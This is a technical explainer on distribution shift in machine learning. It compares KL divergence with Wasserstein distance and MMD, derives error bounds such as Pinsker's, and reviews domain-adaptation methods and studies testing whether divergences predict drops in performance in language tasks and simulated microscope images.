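One popular remedy for covariate shift is to train a network to use only features that have the same distribution in every environment, such as every hospital. This can bring the divergence between the feature distributions close to zero without making the labels any more predictable. Federici et al. tested the approach on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where the colour was a strong but unreliable clue to the label. When the frequency of the digits also varied between environments, the approach did not improve performance on the test data, because the digits needed to predict the label now depended on the environment as much as the colours did. Forcing the feature distributions to match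 may even increase concept shift.

### Distance between inputs

KL divergence ignores how similar inputs are, as in the earlier example of lorries in place of badgers. Suppose the training data are uniform on [0, 1]. New data uniform on [1, 2] and new data uniform on [100, 101] both have infinite divergence, although a model might well predict accurately on the first and is very unlikely to on the second.

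Wasserstein distance, also called earth-mover distance, does take account of how far apart inputs are. Imagine P as a pile of earth that someone has to rearrange into the shape of Q. A plan for the work specifies how much earth goes from each place to each other place, and its cost is the average distance moved. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) gives the formal definition, in which the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

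W(P, Q) = inf E[ ‖x − z‖ ].

Here x has distribution P, z has distribution Q, and the infimum (the lowest achievable value) is over all ways of pairing them up. Moving [1, 2] onto [0, 1] shifts every point by 1, and moving [100, 101] onto [0, 1] shifts every point by 100, so the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 100.

An equivalent formula leads to the other common alternative. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) writes Wasserstein distance as the largest possible difference between the average of a function f over P and its average over Q, where f may change by at most one unit per unit of distance. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is also the largest difference between two averages, as *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) defines it, but over a different set of functions. The usual choice of functions comes from a kernel k, a formula that scores how similar two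 inputs are. The maximum then has a simple form:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(x, z)],

with x and x′ drawn independently from P, and z and z′ from Q. It compares the similarity within each data set with the similarity between the two.

The table compares the measures for training data uniform on [0, 1]. The MMD column uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − z)²/2), which falls from 1 for identical inputs to 0.01 for inputs three units apart.

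| New data uniform on | D(P‖Q) | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| [0.01, 1.01] | infinite | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| [1, 2] | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 0.80 |
| [3, 4] | infinite | 0.69 | 3 | 1.35 |
| [100, 101] | infinite | 0.69 | 100 | 1.36 |

D(P‖Q) is finite when the upper half of the range disappears but infinite when a sensor reads 0.01 too high. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite for the faulty sensor, but it stops growing once the ranges no longer overlap. MMD keeps growing past that point and then levels off, because this kernel assigns almost no similarity to inputs more than a few units apart. With a wider kernel, MMD would level off later but respond less to small shifts.

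Lack of overlap is a practical problem for image data, because realistic images fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training networks that generate images, illustrates the problem with two parallel line segments in a plane. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) shows that KL is infinite in both directions and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2 however narrow the gap between the segments, while the Wasserstein distance equals the gap. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) makes a similar point about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly to fool a model. If no input moves by more than ε, the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, but the altered inputs may have no overlap with the originals, and then KL is infinite.

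The drawback of this sensitivity to distance is that somebody has to choose the distance. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves KL unchanged but multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 1.8. If the inputs are age in years and income in euros, income will dominate the distance unless an engineer rescales them. With images, pixel distance may have little to do with meaning. In Arjovsky's example, a classifier learns to recognise cows from photographs taken on grass and then has to recognise them on beaches. Beaches are far from grass in pixel distance, though the cows are the same. MMD has the same difficulty, since its kernel determines which inputs count as alike.

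Wasserstein distance is also less suitable than KL for rare dangers. In the wolf example, where KL is infinite, only about 1% of the mass has to move, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 1% of the average distance between a wolf picture and a training picture. Wasserstein distance doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant features either. Shifting 1,000 of them by 0.1 each gives a distance of 3.2, while shifting the one feature that matters by a full unit gives a distance of 1. That is better than KL's ten-to-one ratio, but the irrelevant shift still gets the larger distance.

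The measures also differ in how easy they are to calculate. MMD needs only the average similarity over pairs of samples. Wasserstein distance requires only sorting both samples in one dimension, but *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* notes that explicit calculation is difficult in general. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) warns that estimates of KL and related divergences can converge arbitrarily slowly, and favours the family that includes Wasserstein distance and MMD. That advantage is clearer for MMD, because the number of samples needed to estimate Wasserstein distance also rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

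Neither alternative detects a change in the labels if it uses only the inputs. Oda tested this on 202 pairs of data sets, some with covariate shift and some with concept shift. MMD and a version of Wasserstein distance never scored a pair with concept shift above a pair with covariate shift, while his own estimate of I(y; t|x) always did. An older nearest-neighbour estimator of the same quantity did equally well on these data, so the result does not depend on his technique.

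MMD may miss a change in the link between inputs and labels even when it includes the labels. Oda also built synthetic versions of two data sets with shuffled labels, which destroyed that link. MMD over inputs and labels together rose by no more than 0.0014, which is within its noise, while the estimate of I(y; t|x) rose to between 0.04 and 0.07 nats. This is probably because a single label has little influence on the similarity of two records with many features. By the chain rule, a change in the labels given the inputs adds its full amount to KL, however many inputs there are.

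## What does the divergence guarantee about errors on new data?

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. If the loss has a maximum, the divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels limits how much a model's average loss can rise when the data change. This guarantee is useful only for small shifts, and part of it depends on labels that the model's users often don't have.

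### A bound for losses with a maximum

Suppose the loss ℓ(x, y) always lies between 0 and M. For an error rate, ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so M is 1. The rise in average loss is

E_P[ℓ] − E_Q[ℓ] = Σ ℓ(x, y) [P(x, y) − Q(x, y)].

Dropping the pairs that became rarer cannot lower the sum, because they contribute zero or less. Replacing ℓ with M for the remaining pairs cannot lower it either. The result is M times the total probability gained by the pairs that became more common. That gain is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). It equals half the sum of |P − Q| because the other pairs lost the same amount.

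Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that TV(P, Q) is at most √(D(P‖Q)/2). Therefore

E_P[ℓ] ≤ E_Q[ℓ] + M √(D(P‖Q)/2),

where D(P‖Q) is the joint divergence. With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows the error rate to rise by up to 0.1, or ten percentage points. At 2 nats the allowed rise reaches 1, so from there on the bound gives no information. A related inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, replaces the square root with √(1 − e^(−D)). That stays below 1, but it is already 0.93 at 2 nats.

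Suppose that, in the example of deer, foxes and badgers, the pictures of each species look the same as before and only the species' shares change. The joint divergence is then 0.092 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the error rate can rise by at most 21.5 percentage points. The total variation distance is 20 points, which is how far the share of deer fell. A classifier that recognised every deer but no fox or badger would go from 30% errors to 50%, a rise only 1.5 points below Pinsker's bound.

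Total variation is symmetric, so the bound also holds with D(Q‖P). In the wolf example, D(P‖Q) is infinite and gives no guarantee, but D(Q‖P) is 0.010 nats, which limits the rise in the error rate to 7.1 percentage points. The true limit is one point, since only 1% of the pictures are new. The divergence used for an alarm should have the new data first, but a guarantee about the error rate can use whichever order gives the smaller value.

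### An exact statement for logarithmic loss

Classifiers usually train on logarithmic loss, −ln m(y|x), where m(y|x) is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This loss has no maximum, but it splits exactly into two parts:

−ln m(y|x) = −ln P(y|x) + ln [ P(y|x) / m(y|x) ].

Averaging over the new data gives

E_P[−ln m(y|x)] = H_P(y|x) + E_P[ D(P(y|x)‖m(y|x)) ].

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy, the loss that remains even if a model predicts the right probabilities. The second is the model's excess loss, which is why *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures generalisation error as the average KL divergence of the true distribution from the learned one.

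If a model matches the training label probabilities at every input, its excess loss on new data equals the concept term, as in the lender example. Covariate shift of any size adds nothing to this excess, but it can raise the model's total loss if the new inputs are harder to predict. For the lender, moving from 50% to 70% low-income applicants with unchanged default rates raises even a perfect model's loss by 0.060 nats.

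Covariate shift adds to the excess when a model is imperfect. Suppose the lender's model predicts 10% defaults for low incomes instead of the true 20%. That error adds 0.044 nats per low-income applicant, so the average excess rises from 0.022 to 0.031 nats as these applicants become more common. If their default rate also rises to 30%, the excess reaches 0.108 nats, more than five times that of a model that matched the training rates exactly. A model that predicted 30% from the start would have no excess on the new data.

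"At every input" is a strong condition, because training loss covers only the inputs that occur in training.

### Training a network to lower the bound

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, turned the Pinsker bound into a training method. They had labelled training data and unlabelled data from the setting where the model would be used. To cap the logarithmic loss at M, they suggest preventing the classifier from giving any label a probability below e^(−M). With M = 3, this minimum is about 5%, which is possible only with fewer than about 20 labels, because the minimums would otherwise add up to more than 100%.

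They apply the bound to the network's internal representation z of each input, rather than to the input itself:

new loss ≤ training loss + M √( ½ [ D(P(z)‖Q(z)) + E_P[ D(P(y|z)‖Q(y|z)) ] ] ).

Training can change z, so it can make the first divergence smaller. The method minimises the training loss plus β D(P(z)‖Q(z)), where β sets the penalty's strength. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this order suits the task, as it suits a safety alarm, because it penalises new representations where training ones were scarce and tolerates training representations that don't occur in the new data. They also found that adding D(Q‖P) with a very small weight helped a little.

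The penalty takes little compute because the network is probabilistic. For each input, it outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, from which it draws z. Each training step uses a batch of training inputs and a batch of new inputs. Averaging the Gaussians in each batch gives a mixture that approximates the density of z for that data set. The program draws one z for each new input, subtracts its log density under the training mixture from its log density under the new mixture, and averages the differences. The estimate is biased for small batches. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, accuracy was 93.4% with batches of 128 or 256 and 89.5% with batches of 32.

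The table gives accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks. In the first, the labelled digits are upright and the new ones are rotated by 15 to 75 degrees. In the second, the labelled images are computer renderings of objects and the new ones are photographs. The third covers every transfer between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. MMD here means a method that aligns the representations using maximum mean discrepancy.

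| Benchmark | Ordinary training | MMD | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, average | 58.4 | 68.6 | 86.4 |
| Renderings to photographs | 39.1 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| Four picture styles, average | 60.6 | 66.3 | 69.1 |

These gains are large, and a probabilistic network without the penalty did no better on average than ordinary training in the first and third benchmarks. But the method can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 49.3% to 39.1% when the labelled pictures were sketches and the new ones were photographs. The experiments support using the penalty in training, though accuracy doesn't measure how close the bound was to the actual loss.

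### When alignment breaks the labelling rule

The bound has another term, the divergence between the label probabilities given z, which the penalty does not control. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this term cannot exceed the concept term for the original inputs if three conditions hold. The representation must keep all the information about the label that the training inputs contain, averaging the label probabilities over z must recover Q(y|x) exactly, and the ratio P(x, y)/Q(x, y) must stay below some finite number N. They regard the first two as goals that training approaches.

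Approaching them may not be enough. Suppose machine A makes sound parts 10 cm long and faulty ones 11 cm long, while machine B makes faulty parts 20 cm long and sound ones 21 cm long. Half of each machine's parts are faulty. Machine B made one in 1,000 of the parts in the training data and all of the new parts. The labelling rule is the same in both data sets, so the concept term is zero. The covariate term is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, because each of B's two lengths is 1,000 times as common in the new data.

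Suppose the representation z keeps only the last digit of the length. Zeros and ones are equally common in both data sets, so the alignment is perfect and D(P(z)‖Q(z)) is zero. A classifier that labels parts ending in zero as sound makes one mistake per 1,000 training parts but gets every new part wrong. The concept term given z is 6.9 nats. Alignment has moved the whole divergence from D(P(z)‖Q(z)), which can be estimated from unlabelled data, into the concept term, which requires labels.

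This doesn't contradict the proof. The representation lost only 0.008 nats of information about the training labels, but the ratio N is 1,000 here, so the loss on new data can be up to 1,000 times as large. If B were missing from the training data, N would be infinite and the theorem would not apply.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which a classifier with aligned features and low training error still fails on the new data. It also proves a lower bound on the sum of the error rates on the training and new data when the label shares differ. For example, if the representations have the same distribution in both data sets, the classifier calls the same share of parts faulty in both. If the true shares are 50% and 10%, the two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution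 Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when label shares differ, joint error gets worse as alignment improves.

In a related case from Arjovsky's thesis, the one reliable cause of the label has a different mean in each environment, so forcing the features to have the same distribution across environments removes the useful information. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that alignment won't help when the labelling rule changes a lot. The parts example is more worrying, because the rule did not change there and the training method created the concept shift.

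### The worst case over all nearby distributions

An engineer who expects a small shift but doesn't know its form might choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error, meaning its error rate on the least favourable distribution within ε nats of the training distribution. For classification errors, this is no different from ordinary training. KL is one of the f-divergences, a family of measures built from the density ratio. Arjovsky states that for every f-divergence, one classifier has a lower worst-case error than another if and only if it has a lower error on the training distribution. He credits *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), which proves the relationship for 0–1 loss and extends it to finite samples.

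The argument for KL is short. Let e be a classifier's error rate in training and r its error rate on the new data. By the data-processing inequality, the joint divergence is at least the divergence between the two error rates,

r ln(r/e) + (1 − r) ln[ (1 − r)/(1 − e) ].

A distribution that makes all mistakes more common by one factor, and all correct cases rarer by another, has exactly this divergence. The worst error rate is therefore the r at which the expression equals ε. This rate depends on the classifier only through e, and rises with e. With ε = 0.1, a classifier with 5% errors has a worst case of 17.3%, and one with 10% errors has a worst case of 25.7%. For the 5% classifier, Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound of 27.4%.

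The equivalence fails when the divergence ball is too large. Restricting the training distribution to the examples a classifier gets wrong produces a distribution with a divergence of −ln e from the original, where e is the classifier's error rate on the training distribution. For e = 5%, the divergence is 3.0 nats. In a ball of that radius, every classifier with an error rate of at least 5% has a worst-case error of 100%, so worst-case error can no longer be used to rank these classifiers.

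The result also depends on 0–1 loss, which counts every mistake equally. With logarithmic loss, the worst distribution puts most weight on the examples with the largest losses, so two models with the same average loss can have different worst-case losses. The 2016 paper treats such losses separately.

The ball must also contain every joint distribution within ε. Arjovsky considers it too wide because it allows any example to become more common. Restricting the possible shifts can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose one makes 5% errors at every hospital, while the other makes 4% errors overall, all of them at a small hospital that supplies 8% of the patients. The second has the lower worst-case error over the full ball. If only the hospitals' shares of patients can change, its error rate could rise to 50%, while the first classifier's would stay at 5%.

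### Differences that the model can detect

KL counts every difference between two data sets, including the watermark in a corner that the classifier ignores. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, count only differences that affect whether two models of the same class agree. For a model h in a class H, their KL version is

D_h(P‖Q) = sup { t E_P[ℓ(h, h′)] − ln E_Q[ e^(tℓ(h, h′)) ] },

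where ℓ(h, h′) is the disagreement between h and another model h′ on an input, and the supremum (the highest value approached) is over all h′ in H and all numbers t. This discrepancy never exceeds the full divergence between the inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1 that satisfies the triangle inequality, they prove

new error ≤ training error + √(2 D_h(P‖Q)) + λ*,

where λ* is the lowest sum of training error and new error that any single model in H achieves.

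The factor under the root is four times the one in the Pinsker bound, so with no concept shift and λ* = 0, the new bound is tighter only if the discrepancy is less than a quarter of the full divergence. In the watermark example, the discrepancy can be zero if no model in H uses the corner with the watermark. But if H includes large neural networks that can use that corner, it could contain a model that agrees with h on every training image and disagrees on every watermarked one, which would make the discrepancy infinite again.

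Wang and Mao also restrict h′ to models with low training error. When all the models involved fit the training data almost perfectly, the square root disappears, and the discrepancy adds about 0.79 times its value to the bound. At 0.02 nats, it adds 0.016, compared with 0.2 in the bound with the square root. The restriction doesn't help with the watermark, because it still allows a model that makes errors only on watermarked images, which has low training error.

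Their training method needs a second classifier that searches for disagreements, which is the kind of adversarial training that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid. However, it performed better on Office-31, which contains pictures of office objects from three sources. Average accuracy was 89.8% for the KL version and 90.1% for the version using both directions of KL, compared with 85.3% for the earlier KL penalty and 76.1% for ordinary training.

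### Rare mistakes that become common

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from a different quantity. For an error level ε, they define

ρ(ε) = inf { Q(E)/P(E) : P(E) ≥ ε },

where E is any set of inputs and the infimum picks out the set whose probability grew by the largest factor. If a model is wrong on at least a share ε of the new inputs, it must be wrong on at least ρ(ε)ε of the training distribution. A model with a lower training error than that is therefore safe at level ε, as long as the correct labels stay the same. Learning to that standard takes roughly 1/ρ(ε) times as many training examples, with an additional logarithmic factor.

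In the camera example, no species more than doubled its share, so ρ is at least ½. The table compares the guarantees for a classifier with a 1% error rate in training.

| Guarantee based on | New error at most |
|---|---|
| Pinsker's inequality | 22.5% |
| Total variation distance | 21% |
| Exact worst case within 0.092 nats | 7.7% |
| Largest growth factor, 2 | 2% |

For an accurate classifier, the growth factor matters far more than KL's average. It also has a finite value for the wolves. At ε = 5%, the worst set consists of all the wolves and 4% of other pictures, so ρ is 0.81. A classifier that errs on less than 4% of the training pictures therefore errs on less than 5% of the new ones. At ε = 1%, the worst set is the wolves alone, and ρ is zero.

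Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem does not cover most of the cases that matter in practice, because new data often include inputs that never occurred in training. In their example, which resembles the watermark, a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on images that all have a red pixel in the top left corner. A new image has a yellow pixel there instead, so ρ is zero at every level.

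The remedy is to require overlap only on the features that the model uses and those that determine the true label. The other features may change in any way. Both sets are necessary because a model could learn to reverse its answer when the pixel is yellow, and the training images would not reveal this. For models that use at most k of n features, the number of training examples needed grows with k log n, so adding many irrelevant features raises that number only slightly.

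### What can be calculated without new labels

Each guarantee includes something that unlabelled inputs cannot supply. The table assumes that the training data have labels and the new data don't.

| Guarantee | Available from inputs and training labels | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker bound | Training loss, covariate term | Concept term |
| Logarithmic loss identity | Neither term | Entropy and excess loss on new data |
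| Nguyen and colleagues | Training loss, divergence between representations | Concept term given z |
| Wang and Mao | Training error, discrepancy | λ* |
| Aaronson and colleagues | Training error, overlap on the features the model uses | Features that determine the true label, and whether the rule has changed |

Even the available terms are estimates when they are computed from samples. The overlap between the training and new distributions is especially hard to estimate for continuous inputs, because one can always draw a set around the new samples that contains no training sample.

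If the labelling rule has not changed and training covers all the new inputs, weighting each training loss by the density ratio P(x)/Q(x) and averaging gives the new loss without new labels. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that the rule is unchanged. In the parts example, λ* is zero for models that use the full length, but almost 1 for models that use only the last digit, even though the unlabelled data look perfectly aligned in that case.

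Labeling a modest number of new examples can make much of this theory unnecessary. With 300 labeled examples chosen at random from the new data, the true error rate on that data exceeds the rate observed in the sample by more than 7.1 percentage points at most 5% of the time, whatever the shift. The Pinsker bound allows error to rise by the same 7.1 points when the joint divergence is 0.01 nats, a value nobody can verify without labels.

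## How well does the divergence predict a drop in performance?

The guarantees put an upper limit on the rise in error, but an engineer usually wants to predict the rise itself. To test whether a divergence can do this, researchers collect many pairs of data sets, train a model on one member of each pair, test it on the other, and compare the drops in performance with the divergences. They usually summarise the result with the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 if the drops increase exactly linearly with the divergence and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variation in the drops that the best straight line accounts for, so when r is 0.4, the line accounts for only 16%.

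### Early work on tagging

Much of the evidence comes from language processing, where word counts make the divergence easy to calculate. In *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*, Van Asch and Daelemans (2010) tried to predict how well a part-of-speech tagger, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, would work on text unlike the text used to develop it. They tried several measures, including KL and Rényi divergence, and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as the Rényi divergence increased.

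Rényi divergence generalises KL with a parameter α:

D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence approaches D(P‖Q) as α approaches 1. For α between 0 and 1, it is finite as long as the two distributions share some words, which is convenient because new text almost always contains words that the training text lacks. But its value depends on α. In the wolf example, where KL is infinite, the Rényi divergence is about 1 nat for α = 0.99 and 0.09 nats for α = 0.9.

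Other researchers also linked different divergences to performance. A later paper, *An analytical approach to similarity measure selection*, noted that there was still no consensus on which divergence to use.

### Twelve measures compared

In *Domain Divergences* (2020), Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues compared twelve measures on three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, finding names of people, places and organisations, and classifying reviews as positive or negative. They used eight data sets for each of the first two tasks and five kinds of review for the third, which made 130 train–test combinations by their count. They further trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, for each task.

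They calculated KL, Jensen–Shannon and Rényi divergence from how often each word occurred in the two data sets, after removing very common words such as "the" and keeping the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. They calculated Wasserstein distance and MMD from DistilBERT's internal representations of the text. The classifier-based distance in the table comes from a model trained to tell the two data sets apart, and it is large when that model makes few mistakes. Shared vocabulary is the proportion of the new data set's words that also occur in the training set, so its correlation with the drop in performance should be negative.

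| Measure | Tagging | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.715 |
| Rényi, α = 0.99 | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Shared vocabulary | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| Classifier-based distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Wasserstein | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
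| Cosine | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

Ignoring the sign of the correlation, KL ranks fifth of the twelve measures for tagging, eighth for names and second for reviews. It accounts for about half of the variation in the drops for reviews, but only about 15% for tagging and names. Counting shared words worked better than KL for both of these tasks. For tagging, this fits an earlier claim, which Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues cite, that unknown words cause most errors.

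The small gaps in the table don't mean much. Five kinds of review make only 20 ordered pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for KL's correlation would run from about 0.40 to 0.88. They aren't, because each kind of review appears in eight of them. Changing MMD's kernel also cuts its correlation for names from 0.495 to 0.221, a bigger difference than many of those between measures.

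Symmetric measures also can't account for drops that depend on which dataset is used for training. A tagger trained on a corpus called Lines scored 97.4 out of 100 on the same kind of text and 88.8 on newsgroup posts, a drop of 8.6 points. A tagger trained on newsgroup posts dropped only 2.1 points on Lines. Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same value in both cases, so it can't predict both drops correctly. KL divergence can differ between the two cases, but it was not the better predictor in these experiments.

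The preprint also seems to have a copying error. The tagging scores for the model trained on weblogs and the model trained on question-and-answer pages are identical on seven of the eight test sets and differ by 0.01 on the other. One table gives the weblog model 95.64 on weblog test data, and another gives it 97.03. If the correlations used the duplicated row, up to seven of the 56 tagging pairs are wrong.

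Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues concluded that no measure was best in every case, but simple word-frequency measures remained strong baselines. They recommended the classifier-based distance when there are enough examples to train the classifier, and Jensen–Shannon divergence as an easy alternative. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) had already used classifier-based distances to predict drops in performance without new labels, alongside methods based on the model's confidence.

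The 2020 comparison assumes that the labelling rule stays the same, so it leaves out concept shift. It also casts doubt on whether each data set is a distribution of its own. When the texts were grouped by similarity, many were as close to another data set as to the rest of their own. According to the paper, a drop in performance in such cases may have other causes, such as a different mix of labels.

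### A harder test or a failure to transfer

A drop in score can also mean that the new data are harder for any model. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate this from a real failure to transfer. Suppose a model scores 90 on its own kind of text and 75 on two new kinds, B and C. The "source drop" is 15 points in both cases. But a model trained on B would score 80 on B, while a model trained on C would score only 70 on C. Measured against those scores, the original model is 5 points worse on B and 5 points better on C. Calderon and colleagues call this second comparison the "target drop", and the two are related by

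source drop = target drop + (source model's score on its own data − target model's score on its own data).

The difference in brackets measures how much harder the new data are. The previous section made a similar split for logarithmic loss.

In the 2020 comparison, the target drop accounts for 7.2 of the 8.6 points that the Lines tagger lost on newsgroup posts, so most of that drop is a failure to transfer. With names, much of the drop can come from the difficulty of the new data. Models trained and tested on a standard set of news articles scored 0.90, but those trained and tested on a collection of tweets with rare names scored only 0.50. A news model that did as well on the tweets as a model trained on them would still show a source drop of 40 points. Word frequencies are a poor guide to that kind of difficulty, which may be one reason KL predicted the drop poorly for names.

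Calderon and colleagues measured both the source drop and the target drop in more than 14,000 shifts, using 21 models and seven language tasks, from sentiment analysis to writing summaries. They found that a large source drop often reflected a move to harder data. Anyone who tests a divergence as a predictor should therefore report its correlation with both drops, although measuring the target drop requires labelled data from the new distribution.

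The drop in performance also depended on the model. Larger fine-tuned models (ones trained further for the task) usually lost less, particularly in classification. Large language models given only a few examples in the prompt often did worse than fine-tuned models on familiar data but better on new data. The divergence between two data sets doesn't depend on the model, so it can't explain these differences. Any rule for how many points are lost per nat of divergence has to be fitted again for each model.

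### Choosing among training sets

A divergence may be more useful for choosing training data than for predicting an error rate. In *Knowledge Adaptation*, Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2017) used labelled reviews from three product categories to build a classifier for a fourth. The four categories were books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. They trained one model on each labelled category, then trained another to imitate a weighted average of the three models' predictions, with weights that depended on how similar each category was to the fourth.

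Averaged over the four categories, accuracy was 81.1% without similarity weights and 81.5% with weights from Jensen–Shannon divergence. Weights from Rényi divergence lowered the average to 80.0% and were worse than no weighting in every category. Weights from MMD gave a still lower average of 79.5%. Even the best measure improved accuracy only slightly, and Rényi, Jensen–Shannon and KL divergence were not interchangeable here, although they are closely related.

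The strongest reported correlation comes from Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. They divided the Pile, a text collection, into 1.6 billion examples and wanted to choose useful training text from it for a smaller target data set, such as biomedical abstracts or film reviews.

Their features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words. "Alice is eating" gives five: "Alice", "is", "eating", "Alice is" and "is eating". A hash function, which turns any string into a number by a fixed rule, assigns each one to one of 10,000 buckets. Different words can land in the same bucket, but the list never grows beyond 10,000 entries. Counting how often each bucket occurs gives a distribution for the target text, for a random selection from the Pile and for the selection under test. "KL reduction" is then

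D(target‖random) − D(target‖selected),

averaged over the targets. The target comes first, which is D(P‖Q) in the notation used here. For a small example, suppose that there are three buckets. The target shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, a random selection has 70%, 20% and 10%, and the chosen text has 60%, 25% and 15%. The two divergences are 0.092 and 0.021 nats, so the KL reduction is 0.071 nats.

Xie and colleagues compared eight ways of selecting text, including random choice and expert selection. For each, they continued training RoBERTa, an existing language model, on the selected text, then fine-tuned it on eight tasks and measured its average score. The correlation between KL reduction and average score was 0.82. Their own method had the highest KL reduction and the highest average score. It is more likely to select text whose buckets are more common in the target than in the Pile.

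The correlation of r = 0.82 is much stronger than those for tagging, but it is based on only eight points, so a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.97. The average scores also differ little, from 82.6 for random selection to 83.8 for the best method. Scores on one task, detecting politically one-sided news, varied so much between training runs that this task alone gives the best method's average a standard error of about 0.25 points. Several of the methods also choose text by matching words or word pairs to the target, so their high KL reduction is partly a result of how they select text.

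The authors suggest using KL reduction as a sanity check for future selection methods, which is reasonable because it takes little computation and doesn't require training a language model. They also warn that word pairs capture only superficial overlap.

Ranking training sets for one target is easier than forecasting an error rate, partly because of the formula. The target's own entropy appears in both divergences and cancels, which leaves

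KL reduction = E_P[ ln( selected share / random share ) ],

where the average is over the target's buckets. The target's difficulty and its labelling rule also stay the same for every candidate, so they have less effect on the ranking. To forecast an error rate, an engineer would need to know both, as well as how many points the model loses per nat. A ranking only needs the better training set to have the lower divergence.

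The choice of target can matter more than the choice of method. When Xie and colleagues used text selected for the wrong task, the worst choice for each task lowered the score by 6% on average, and by 30% for the one-sided news task. A low divergence is therefore of little help if the target is unrepresentative.

### Simulated microscope images

Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025), in *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, ran a much larger test on images. High-resolution transmission electron microscopy (HRTEM) sends a beam of electrons through a sample to picture it at atomic scale. The neural networks had to mark the pixels that showed nanoparticles, tiny crystals on a thin film. All the images were simulated, so the researchers knew the correct answer for every pixel and could control the microscope's lens settings exactly.

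They trained more than 12,000 networks. In one series, 3,520 networks learned from images that differed only in focus, from 25 nanometres on one side of a reference point to 25 on the other. Most did best on images about as defocused as their training images. At the reference point, the nanoparticles have the least contrast and are hardest to see. Networks trained on images from that point did better on other images, and networks trained elsewhere usually did worst on images from that point. A shift can therefore improve performance, and its effect depends on which of the two data sets the network was trained on.

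A second series varied focus and four other lens errors at random. In this series, 3,089 networks reached the required training standard, and each was tested under up to 32 new lens conditions, for a total of 72,864 tests.

The raw images were too large for a direct estimate of KL, so the researchers compressed them first. They passed each image through part of a segmentation network with random weights, then shrank the output with a random projection. Next they trained a small classifier to tell which of the two data sets an image came from. They reduced the 256 numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer to eight with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Finally, they estimated the divergence between the two sets of eight-number summaries with a nearest-neighbour formula, which uses the distances between samples to approximate densities.

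In the main text, Rangel DaCosta and Scott write that large KL divergences correlated moderately with larger changes in performance, but that it was hard to tell whether a network would get better or worse. In the supplement, however, they write that KL divergence did not seem to predict the size of the change either. They give no correlation coefficient, so it is difficult to say how strong the "moderate" correlation was.

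The divergence rose sharply when the new images contained less information than the training images and had little overlap with them, which made performance worse. It also rose sharply when the new images contained more information and overlapped strongly with the training images, and in those cases networks often improved. Even an exact KL divergence is never negative, so its sign can't show whether a change is good or bad.

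The researchers' procedure for estimating KL may also have weakened the relationship. The estimates were fairly consistent when the researchers changed the classifier, its training settings or the number of UMAP dimensions. But they say that the values are not calibrated distances, and that they have no theoretical justification for the method. UMAP can also stretch some regions and squeeze others by different amounts in the two data sets, which changes the densities that the final formula is meant to estimate. The results apply to this estimate of KL, and a better one might predict the size of the change more accurately.

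### What the physics added

Two measures taken from the physics of the microscope worked better. The lens transmits some levels of detail strongly and others weakly. Its contrast transfer function, T(q), gives the strength for each level of detail q, and E(q) describes how the finest details fade. The first measure is the amount of information that gets through, relative to that fading:

ε = ∫ |T(q)|² dq / ∫ |E(q)|² dq.

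The second is the overlap between the training lens T and the new lens T′:

σ = ∫ |T(q)| |T′(q)| dq / ∫ |T(q)|² dq.

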